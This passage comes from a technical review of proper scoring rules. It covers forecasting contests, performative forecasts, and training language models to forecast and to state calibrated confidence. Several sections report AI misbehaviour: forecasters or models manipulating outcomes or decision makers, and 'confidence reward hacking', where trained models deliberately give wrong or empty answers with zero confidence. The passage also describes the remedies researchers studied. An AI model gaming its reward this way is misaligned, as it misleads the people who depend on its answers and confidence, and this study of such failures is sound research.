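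The other scores create the same incentive, but its strength varies. In this example, hedging to 0.7 raises the chance of winning from 93.0% to 98.7% under the log score, and from 98.7% to 99.8% under the spherical score. Monroe and colleagues analyse only the Brier score. They also find that two competing forecasters will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

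Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery instead. If Rᵢ is forecaster i's score, scaled to run from 0 to 1 with higher being better, then i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average score of the other n − 1 forecasters).

These probabilities add up to 1. Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so they do best by maximising their own expected score, and under a proper score they do that by reporting honestly. In the example with credences of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster's expected chance of winning under the Brier score is 0.505 for an honest report and 0.499 for a report of 0.91. Dividing each score by the total would also give valid probabilities, but it would not keep forecasters honest, because the total depends on the outcome.

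Skill has little effect on who wins the lottery, and even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning. A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, and the forecasters treat them that way, honesty is still best, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

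Locality does matter for this repair, because a score needs a lower limit to fit between 0 and 1. The log score has no lower limit, and Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can favour forecasters in the order of their expected log scores. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only local proper score, so an organiser who wants this kind of contest has to use a non-local score, such as RPS, which is bounded for any fixed number of outcomes.

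### Forecasts that change the outcome

A newspaper's prediction of a bank run may lead readers to withdraw their money. Researchers call such forecasts performative. The theory of proper scores excludes them by assuming that forecasters can't influence the event. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

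Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's credences once the forecast is public. Suppose a report of r makes the probability of a bank run q = 0.7 + 0.3(r − 0.7). The only honest report is 0.7. But the expected Brier loss is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster can now change the second term, which is the loss from the event's own uncertainty. Reporting more than 0.7 makes a bank run more likely and therefore more predictable. The best reports under three scores are:

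| Score | Best report | Resulting probability of a bank run |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.795 | 0.728 |
| Brier | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Spherical | 1.000 | 0.790 |

The forecaster makes a bank run more likely and also overstates its probability. The shape of the score strongly affects both, with an error of about 0.07 under the log score and 0.21 under the spherical score. Locality and distance have no effect because there are only two outcomes.

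Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations where exactly one report is honest but a different report scores better. With two outcomes, the right choice of score can still make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. At the best-scoring report, the error is the strength of the influence (0.3 in the example) times a ratio: how fast the honest expected score improves as the probability changes, divided by how sharply the score penalizes misreports. For a score built from the exponential function e^(Kr), this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so K = 30 limits the error in the example to 0.01.

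The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport varies greatly with the true probability. With K = 30, the penalty for a small misreport is about 150 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on such a score might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a comparably small error has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

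With three outcomes, even this solution fails. For any given strength of influence, no proper score can guarantee an error below a certain level, and for weak influence that level grows at least in proportion to the influence. The result covers local, non-local and distance-sensitive scores. To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes under the Brier score. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities, treated as vectors, was 0.100, and in a quarter of the cases it was above 0.138.

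Sensitivity to distance can change which outcomes a forecaster tries to bring about. Suppose inflation can be low, moderate or high, and reporting either of two forecasts would make it true: (0.5, 0, 0.5) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first has lower expected log loss (0.69 against 1.10) and Brier loss (0.50 against 0.67). The second has lower expected RPS (0.44 against 0.50) because its outcomes are closer together on average. A forecaster choosing between them would therefore make inflation either low or high under log or Brier loss, but would make all three levels equally likely under RPS.

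Ordinary training gives a model little reason to manipulate outcomes, because each update treats the outcome as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updates of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could still arise. For example, a model might search for the report with the best expected score, or competition might favour models whose forecasts come true. A model that states its confidence in its own answer can also influence the outcome directly, since it can answer wrongly on purpose and report a confidence of 0.

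An obvious repair is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. The forecaster can then try to influence which action they choose. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a good result has a probability of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to the first action and has an expected log loss of 0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision maker chooses the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.56 because the second action's result is easier to predict. Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each forecaster's score. A more predictable action then helps them all equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision maker towards it. In a toy environment, models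 trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and the same training removed manipulation that models had already learned.

Other repairs change what the score measures. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the yes-or-no case and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an estimate of the divergence, which for the Brier score is (r − q)², so that making the event more predictable does not improve the score. If the same forecast led to two independent outcomes, y and y′, the product (r − y)(r − y′) would equal (r − q)² on average. A forecast of a bank run leads to only one outcome, so it would need some other estimate.

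## How the shape of the score changes what a trained forecaster reports

A model that minimises its average loss on events it can't influence has none of these reasons to misreport. With unlimited data and training, and enough flexibility, it would report the same probabilities under every strictly proper score. Real training uses a limited number of outcomes and stops after a set number of steps, and the model may not be able to fit every case. Its reports then depend on how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best report. This steepness differs a great deal between scores, even for yes-or-no events, where locality and distance make no difference.

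### A weight for every threshold

Schervish showed in 1989 that practically every proper score for a yes-or-no event can be written with the threshold weights described earlier. Suppose someone acts whenever the reported probability is above a threshold c. Acting needlessly costs c, and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − c, so at a threshold of 0.1 a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. If the report is q and the event happens, there is a miss at every threshold above q. If it doesn't happen, there is a false alarm at every threshold below q. Giving each threshold a weight ω(c) and adding up the costs produces two losses:

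- If the event happens: ∫ (1 − c) ω(c) dc, from q to 1.
- If it doesn't: ∫ c ω(c) dc, from 0 to q.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² and q², the binary Brier score. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the log score. The score is strictly proper as long as every interval of thresholds has some weight.

Savage's older description, which Gneiting and Raftery put in rigorous form, leads to the same weights. Let H(p) be the expected loss of an honest forecaster with credence p. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that peaks at one half. A forecaster who has credence p but reports r has an expected loss equal to the height, at p, of the tangent to H at r. The tangent never passes below the curve, so reporting p minimizes the expected loss. The more sharply the curve bends, the faster the tangent rises above it, and the weight ω(p) is this curvature, −H″(p). A small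 misreport of size e therefore adds about ½ω(p)e² to the expected loss.

For the spherical score, H(p) is 1 − √(p² + (1 − p)²), which gives a weight of (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2). Misreporting by 0.02 at a credence of 0.5 adds about 0.0008 to the expected log loss, 0.0004 to the Brier loss and 0.0006 to the spherical loss. At a credence of 0.05, the same misreport adds 0.0042, 0.0004 and 0.0002 to the same three losses.

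Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced a family of scores with the weights

ω(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

The beta family takes its name from the probability distribution with the same formula. Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant. As α and β grow together, the weight concentrates around one half and the score approaches the zero-one loss. Unequal values move the peak towards 0 or 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies these scores to AI agents and uses α and β to express how serious different mistakes are. The spherical score is not in the family because its weight peaks in the middle but stays above zero at both ends, which no choice of α and β can reproduce.

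Developers can also mix scores, because their weights add up. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a small decision-making model trained on a combination of the log and Brier scores. The stated reason is that the Brier score limits the penalty for rare confident errors. The combined score still has no such limit, but giving the log score a smaller share reduces the penalty for these errors.

### When the model can't fit every case

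Suppose a model gives one kind of event a probability of 5% and another, equally common kind 50%, but they happen 15% and 30% of the time. If training can only shift both log-odds by the same amount, no shift makes both reports right. Minimising the log score gives reports of 3.6% and 41.4%, while minimising the Brier score gives 2.3% and 31.3%. With the log score, the two errors cancel, so the average report equals the average frequency. Minimising the Brier score makes the second report nearly right but leaves the first far too low, because shifting the log-odds hardly changes a probability that is already close to zero.

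Someone who acts at a threshold of 35% would be better off with the Brier fit, which correctly puts both kinds of event below the threshold. Buja and colleagues recommend choosing a score that concentrates its weight around the decision threshold. They expect this to help rigid models, such as linear ones, more than flexible ones. A large language model is very flexible, but a short fine-tuning run may not use much of that flexibility.

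The log score has an advantage when the model can fit the true probabilities. Its weight is 1/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it counts the most predictable outcomes most heavily, as an efficient estimate should. Buja and colleagues point out that the Brier score treats outcomes with probabilities near 0 or 1 as much less reliable than they are. They consider this a minor concern in practice, where the bigger problem is usually a model that doesn't fit.

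### How hard one outcome pushes

When a developer trains directly on token probabilities, the model computes its probability q from a logit, the logarithm of the odds. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is

(q − y) ω(q) q(1 − q),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Under the log score, the weight cancels the factor q(1 − q) and leaves q − y, so the push on the logit is just the error. Under the other two scores the factor remains, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

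If an event happens after the model gave it a probability of 1%, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit has a size of 0.99 for the log score, 0.020 for the Brier score and 0.010 for the spherical score. At a report of 50%, the sizes are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.35. So the 1% report moves the model about twice as much as the 50% report under the log score, but only about a thirteenth as much under the Brier score and less than a thirtieth as much under the spherical score. A model that starts out confidently wrong can therefore learn slowly from the Brier or spherical score, even though its loss is close to the maximum. The small slope is useful when the outcome was recorded incorrectly, because it limits how much that error moves the model.

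### How much reward a better number earns

The slope of the score does not directly affect training when the model writes its probability as text and learns by reinforcement, because training depends on the differences between the rewards of the sampled numbers. For a single outcome, all strictly proper scores rank the numbers in the same order, with higher numbers better if the event happened, and differ only in the size of the gaps between rewards.

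The table shows the reward gained by reporting a higher probability for an event that happens. Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) are the beta-family scoring rules with those values of α and β, each scaled so that its weights add up to 1.

| Reward | Weight at threshold c | From 0.02 to 0.10 | From 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Brier | 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Spherical | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 0.09 | 0.125 |
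| Beta(2,8) | 72c(1 − c)⁷ | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Beta(8,8) | 51,480c⁷(1 − c)⁷ | 0.00003 | 0.13 |

The ratio between the last two columns matters more than the size of the numbers, because common optimisers rescale their updates, which largely cancels any constant factor. Under the log reward, the improvement at the low end earns almost nine times as much as the one in the middle. Under the spherical reward it earns less than the one in the middle, and under Beta(8,8) it earns almost nothing.

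These differences can change which probability earns the higher average reward. Suppose a model reports either 0.02 or 0.10 for a kind of event that happens 5.5% of the time. The average log reward is 0.008 higher for 0.10, but the average Brier reward is 0.0008 higher for 0.02, and the average spherical reward is also higher for 0.02. All three average rewards are highest for 0.055, but a model seldom samples every number it might need.

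### Five rewards on the same news questions

Earlier work on training language models to forecast often used a single score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to reward a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to predict whether the risks that companies disclose to US regulators would materialise. On 500 test questions, training lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.2381 to 0.1979 and its ECE from 0.1419 to 0.0287. This shows that a Brier reward can work well, but it doesn't show whether another score would have worked as well or better.

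A later experiment from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, compares the scores directly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on each of the five rewards in the table above. Their questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a named candidate would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. Each question included summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and the answer was known 7 to 90 days later. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing.

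The model answered each training question eight times, each time reasoning in text and then writing a probability. Training used a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the eight answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which preserved the size of the differences between rewards. It lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, which is less than one pass through the questions. Scoring treated probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 and those above 0.999 as 0.999, which limited the log loss to about 6.9.

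Each model made five forecasts per test question. In the results below, AUROC compares the forecasts for events that happened with those for events that didn't. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other three measures.

| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
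| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (base model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Training on any of the five rewards improved the Brier score, and the choice among the first four made little difference. The Brier-trained model beat the base model by 0.0213 (95% confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314) but beat the log-trained model by only 0.0005. The differences in calibration were larger. The log-trained model had the lowest ECE, and the Beta(8,8) model's ECE was only slightly lower than the base model's.

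The model trained on the Beta(8,8) reward also earned the lowest Beta(8,8) reward of the five trained models on the test questions. This may be because Beta(8,8) puts little weight on probabilities far from 50%, and many of the events were unlikely. If a model samples forecasts between 0.02 and 0.10 for a question, they all receive nearly the same reward, so the model learns almost nothing from that question. Even a developer who cares only about decisions near 50% might therefore do better to train on the Brier score.

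### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can reach the same Brier score with different mixes of bias, information and noise. Bias is how far the forecasts are too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in the forecasts that goes with the outcomes, and noise is the rest of the variation. Turtel and colleagues separated the three using a method that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. The method treats each event as the result of a hidden, normally distributed quantity crossing a threshold, and estimates how closely the forecasts follow that quantity.

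By this estimate, the log and Brier rewards each reduced the base model's Brier score by about 10%. Of the log-trained model's reduction, 6.1 percentage points came from less bias, 2.6 from less noise and 1.3 from more information. For the Brier-trained model, the figures were 5.8, 0.4 and 3.7. The Brier-trained model therefore learned more about which events would happen, but its forecasts were noisier than the log-trained model's. The Beta(8,8) model gained about as much information as the Brier-trained one, but became noisier than the base model.

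If the Brier-trained model is better informed but noisier, averaging its forecasts should help it more. Turtel and colleagues scored the median of each model's five forecasts, and the results fit this prediction. Taking the median improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038, to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's by 0.0026, to 0.1627. With the median, the Brier-trained model even had the lower log loss, at 0.5029 against 0.5050. A developer who can run several forecasts per question may thus prefer a different reward from one who needs a single reliable answer.

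Lower bias accounted for more than half of the estimated improvement under every reward. Only 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, and all the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the base model did. This suggests that the base model had overestimated how often such events happen, and that much of what it learned in training was to lower its forecasts. Doing so improves forecasts on questions of this kind, but could make them worse on a set of questions where most answers were yes. Turtel and colleagues did not test the models on such a set.

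### Repeating the runs

Two training runs with the same reward can differ by chance, because the model samples different responses. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs three times each, and the small difference in Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.7395. The single comparison in the table is therefore no evidence that training on the Brier score gives a better Brier score than training on the log score.

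The difference in calibration held up better. Average ECE was 0.0426 for the log-trained models and 0.0655 for the Brier-trained ones, though the worst log run (0.0632) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.0589). Every log run had a lower log loss than every Brier run, but only narrowly for the closest pair (0.5184 and 0.5195).

The difference in information and noise also reappeared. The Brier-trained models gained 2.5 percentage points from information but lost 2.3 to noise and 1.2 to bias, compared with the log-trained models. More information raises AUROC and more noise lowers it, which could explain why the two groups had the same AUROC.

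The spherical and beta rewards were each run only once, so their rankings could depend a good deal on chance. Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate, chosen from within a recommended range, for all five rewards, which may have favoured some of them. Average response length varied from 363 tokens under the spherical reward to 2,692 under Beta(8,8), so some models had far more room to reason. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because the model with the longest responses did worst. All the results come from one base model and one set of questions.

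### Scores over a whole vocabulary

Locality can matter when a model learns to predict the next token, because there are tens of thousands of possible outcomes. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describe their work as the first to train text generation on proper scores other than the log score. They applied each score to one token at a time, given the true text before it, to avoid having to score whole passages. If the predicted probabilities are right for every token, the probability of the whole passage is right too, so the combined score is still strictly proper.

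If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 might all be on one other token or be split evenly among 40. The gradient of the log score with respect to the correct token's logit is 0.40 in both cases. When the 0.4 is split among 40 tokens instead of placed on one, the gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.20 under the Brier score and from 0.26 to 0.01 under the spherical score. The non-local scores therefore act mainly on wrong tokens with high probability and do little to reduce a long tail of unlikely ones.

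Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. Models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. They suggest that the log score's larger gradients help early in training, but also note that they used settings earlier researchers had chosen for the log score. If a new model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the gradient on the correct token's logit is about 1 under the log score, 0.006 under the spherical score and 0.00006 under the Brier score. This ranking matches the results and supports the gradient explanation, although optimisers that rescale their updates would offset part of the difference.

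The other scores did better as a second stage of training. Shao and colleagues trained an English–German model with the log score, then switched to another score for the last quarter or so of the steps. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. The gains were larger when they trained the language model LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. Its average BLEU over four translation tasks was 17.6 with the log score, 20.9 with the Brier score and 21.0 with the spherical score. For LLaMA-13B, the averages were 20.7, 22.4 and 22.1.

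BLEU grades the text a model produces, not its probabilities, so these gains are not evidence of better calibration. In the English–German model, switching to the Brier or spherical score improved the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU, but made the log score much worse. This fits the calculation above, since the Brier and spherical scores barely penalise a model for letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens drift towards zero, while the log score penalises it heavily whenever one of those tokens occurs.

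Shao and colleagues ran into the same problem with label smoothing, which leaves some probability on every token to prevent overconfidence. In their example with 100 labels, the target gives 0.901 to one label and 0.001 to each of the others. A model that puts all its probability on the most likely label has an infinite expected log loss. But its expected Brier loss is 0.198, against 0.188 for the target, and its expected spherical loss is 0.09900, against 0.09895, so learning the small probabilities barely improves either score. They therefore added a log penalty for any label whose probability falls below its target minimum. On ten smaller translation datasets, this raised the average BLEU of Brier fine-tuning from 33.63 to 34.49, while smoothing without the penalty raised it to 33.80.

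Later researchers have used the Brier score both to evaluate text models and to train them. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses it to evaluate models that produce text without computing a probability for each token. This is possible because the sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples match, which one can estimate by sampling. As ordinary models trained, this measure closely tracked the log loss, with a correlation of −0.966 (negative because better models have a higher measure but a lower loss). Shao and colleagues saw the two scores diverge only after switching the training loss, so close agreement in ordinary training doesn't make the scores interchangeable as objectives.

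*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses Brier and related power scores as training losses for tokens, and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) adapts squared scoring to models that generate text through continuous representations. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) applies the Brier score to whole answers, treating the model's distribution over final answers as a forecast of the correct one. Unlike a reward for correct answers alone, this score includes the penalty for concentrated forecasts that makes it proper.

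## Adding a calibration score to a reward for correct answers

A model that states its confidence in its own answer can make a perfect forecast by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. A model that forecasts the news can't do this because it can't change what happens.

Suppose a model is trained only for calibration, with the negative binary Brier score as its reward. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving that answer with 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. The log and spherical scores have the same weakness.

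Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this solution in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took a model that answered 63.0% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all zero, though a Brier score and ECE of zero would normally indicate perfect calibration. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the log score alone and on the Brier score alone, and in both cases its accuracy was below 0.1% on all four of their datasets. They call this behaviour confidence reward hacking.

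One remedy is to apply the calibration reward only to the part of the response after the answer. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but the stated confidences hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. The other remedy, adding a bonus for right answers, works only if the bonus is large enough.

### How large the bonus must be

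Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right, and suppose a right answer earns a bonus of 1. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so under a proper score the best report is still p. An honest model's expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which makes its expected reward

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p and is never below the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer earns. If the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A developer could easily make this mistake, because the doubled loss is Brier's original score, which sums over both outcomes. With the log score, the expected reward is p minus the entropy, which is negative whenever p is below 0.648.

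| Chance of being right | Bonus and Brier | Bonus and doubled Brier | Bonus and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the last two rewards, a model maximizes its expected reward by attempting the questions it is likely to get right and deliberately failing the rest. Intermediate strategies, such as answering carelessly and stating a moderate confidence, don't earn more, because all three curves are convex and a convex curve is highest at one end of any range.

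Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let λ be the bonus, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the losses for stating a confidence of q in a right and a wrong answer. The best expected reward never falls as p rises if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

To see why, suppose p increases slightly. The model earns the bonus and incurs the loss for right answers more often, and it incurs the loss for wrong answers less often. The expected reward therefore changes at a rate of λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). The model's report also changes, but this has no first-order effect on the expected reward because the honest report was already the best one.

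The difference between the two losses is largest at p = 0, where it is 1 for the Brier and spherical scores and 2 for the doubled Brier score. For the log score, the difference grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough for every question. Every bounded score has some bonus that is large enough, but the doubled Brier score shows that a given bonus can still be too small for a bounded score. Locality doesn't matter here because there are only two outcomes.

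Tan and colleagues extend the result to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. A smooth reward of this kind is safe if and only if it is proper and f(c) is at least g(c) when c is near 0. Under a proper reward, f never falls and g never rises as c increases, so if f is at least g near 0, it is at least g at every confidence. The log reward is proper but doesn't meet the second condition. At a confidence of 0.1, it gives a right answer 1 − 2.30 = −1.30 and a wrong one −0.11. The ordinary Brier score gives them 0.19 and −0.01.

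### Training with a bonus and a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues tested a reward that combined a bonus of 1 for a correct answer with the ordinary Brier loss. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model reasoned in text, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and then stated a confidence. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

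For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone. They also trained separate classifiers, as large as the model, to read its responses and predict whether they were right. One classifier minimised the log score and another the Brier score. A classifier can't change the answers it grades, so using the log score here can't encourage deliberate errors.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other tasks | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | ECE on five other tasks |
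|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Correctness, with log classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Correctness, with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration on the trained tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the improvement did not come only from lowering every confidence to the average. On mathematics, the classifiers separated right from wrong answers better than the model trained on the combined reward, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Calibration on other tasks was still poor, with an ECE of more than 0.2.

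The log classifier generalised better after training on HotpotQA, but the Brier classifier did after training on mathematics, so these results are no reason to prefer either score.

The reward affected calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the combined reward to skip that discussion, its HotpotQA ECE rose only to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to add one, its ECE was still 0.34. Compared with correctness-only training, the combined reward also lowered HotpotQA ECE for two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy within one percentage point in both cases.

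### When the bonus is too small

In an appendix, Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier loss with the log loss and kept the bonus at 1. They first used an artificial task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. The Brier-trained model was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The log-trained model almost always answered −1 with a confidence of 0. The theory predicts this, since a 34% chance of being right is far below the threshold of 0.648.

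On HotpotQA the log-trained model did not collapse, but it was slightly worse than the Brier-trained one, with 59.5% accuracy against 62.1% and an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03. The test questions in this comparison came with both relevant paragraphs, so the results would not reveal a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing.

Tan and colleagues looked for that pattern. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on four datasets and tested it on questions grouped by difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified resembles the training set that Damani and colleagues used. Its easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, its medium ones keep one and its hard ones keep neither. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers after training with different rewards.

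| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.323 | 0.657 |
| Bonus and log | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.647 |
| Bonus and doubled Brier | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.319 | 0.651 |
| Bonus and Brier | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.511 | 0.312 | 0.650 |
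| Bonus and scaled log | 0.627 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.314 | 0.654 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the log reward reduced the number of questions the model answered correctly by 68% on easy questions and 90% on hard ones. The doubled Brier reward reduced it by 16% and 54%. The reductions were larger on hard questions and under the log reward, and both patterns fit the theory. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

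On the other datasets, an unsafe reward didn't always cause this behaviour. Accuracy on DeepMath fell to about zero under both unsafe rewards at every level of difficulty. But on hard BigMath problems, the model lost only 15% of its right answers under the log reward and about 1% under the doubled Brier reward, even though it was right just a third of the time and so had a strong incentive to give up. There was almost no loss on ordinary HotpotQA, where every question comes with its relevant paragraphs. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model gives up. Training can reinforce wrong answers given with very low confidence only if the model happens to produce some, so its initial behaviour may matter as well as its accuracy.

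The scaled log reward in the last row multiplies the log loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which Tan and colleagues converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. This range limits the log loss to at most ln 202, or about 5.3. Scaling lowers that maximum to 1, the size of the bonus, so the bonus exactly offsets the loss for a right answer given at the lowest confidence. Without scaling, the bonus would have to be about 5.3 to do this. Other researchers have used clipped log rewards, which also rely on a limit of this kind.

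### Thresholds for answering

If giving up earns 0, a reward with too small a bonus works like an exam that favours leaving hard questions blank. Kalai and colleagues explicitly proposed such an exam in *Nature* in 2026 to discourage models from guessing. In Tan and colleagues' restatement, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold given to the model. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

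The unsafe rewards also have thresholds, 0.648 for the log reward and 0.5 for the doubled Brier reward, but the developer didn't choose them. The model has no incentive to abstain openly, since nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns as much as "I don't know".

Weighting the exam over many thresholds, as with the proper scores described earlier, produces a reward for a stated confidence. A model that states a confidence of c counts as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If threshold t has a weight of w(t), the two rewards are:

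- For a right answer: ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to c.
- For a wrong answer: −∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to c.

With a weight of 2(1 − t), the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which Damani and colleagues used. With equal weights, they are c and c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier–log hybrid, because it resembles half the Brier-based reward at low confidences and the log score at high ones. They prove that the safe rewards are exactly those a developer can build this way, after adding constants that don't favour wrong answers.

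Some developers may want a model to abstain when it is very unsure. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a safe reward and subtracting its value at a chosen confidence t, separately for right and wrong answers. With the Brier-based reward, the best expected reward for a sincere answer is then (p − t)², where p is the chance that the answer is right. This starts to rise at p = t, as they intend, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns t². A sincere answer therefore earns more than a deliberately wrong one only when p is above 2t. A developer who wants the model to answer when it has at least a 60% chance of being right would have to set t to 0.3.

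### Rewards that tolerate overconfidence or underconfidence

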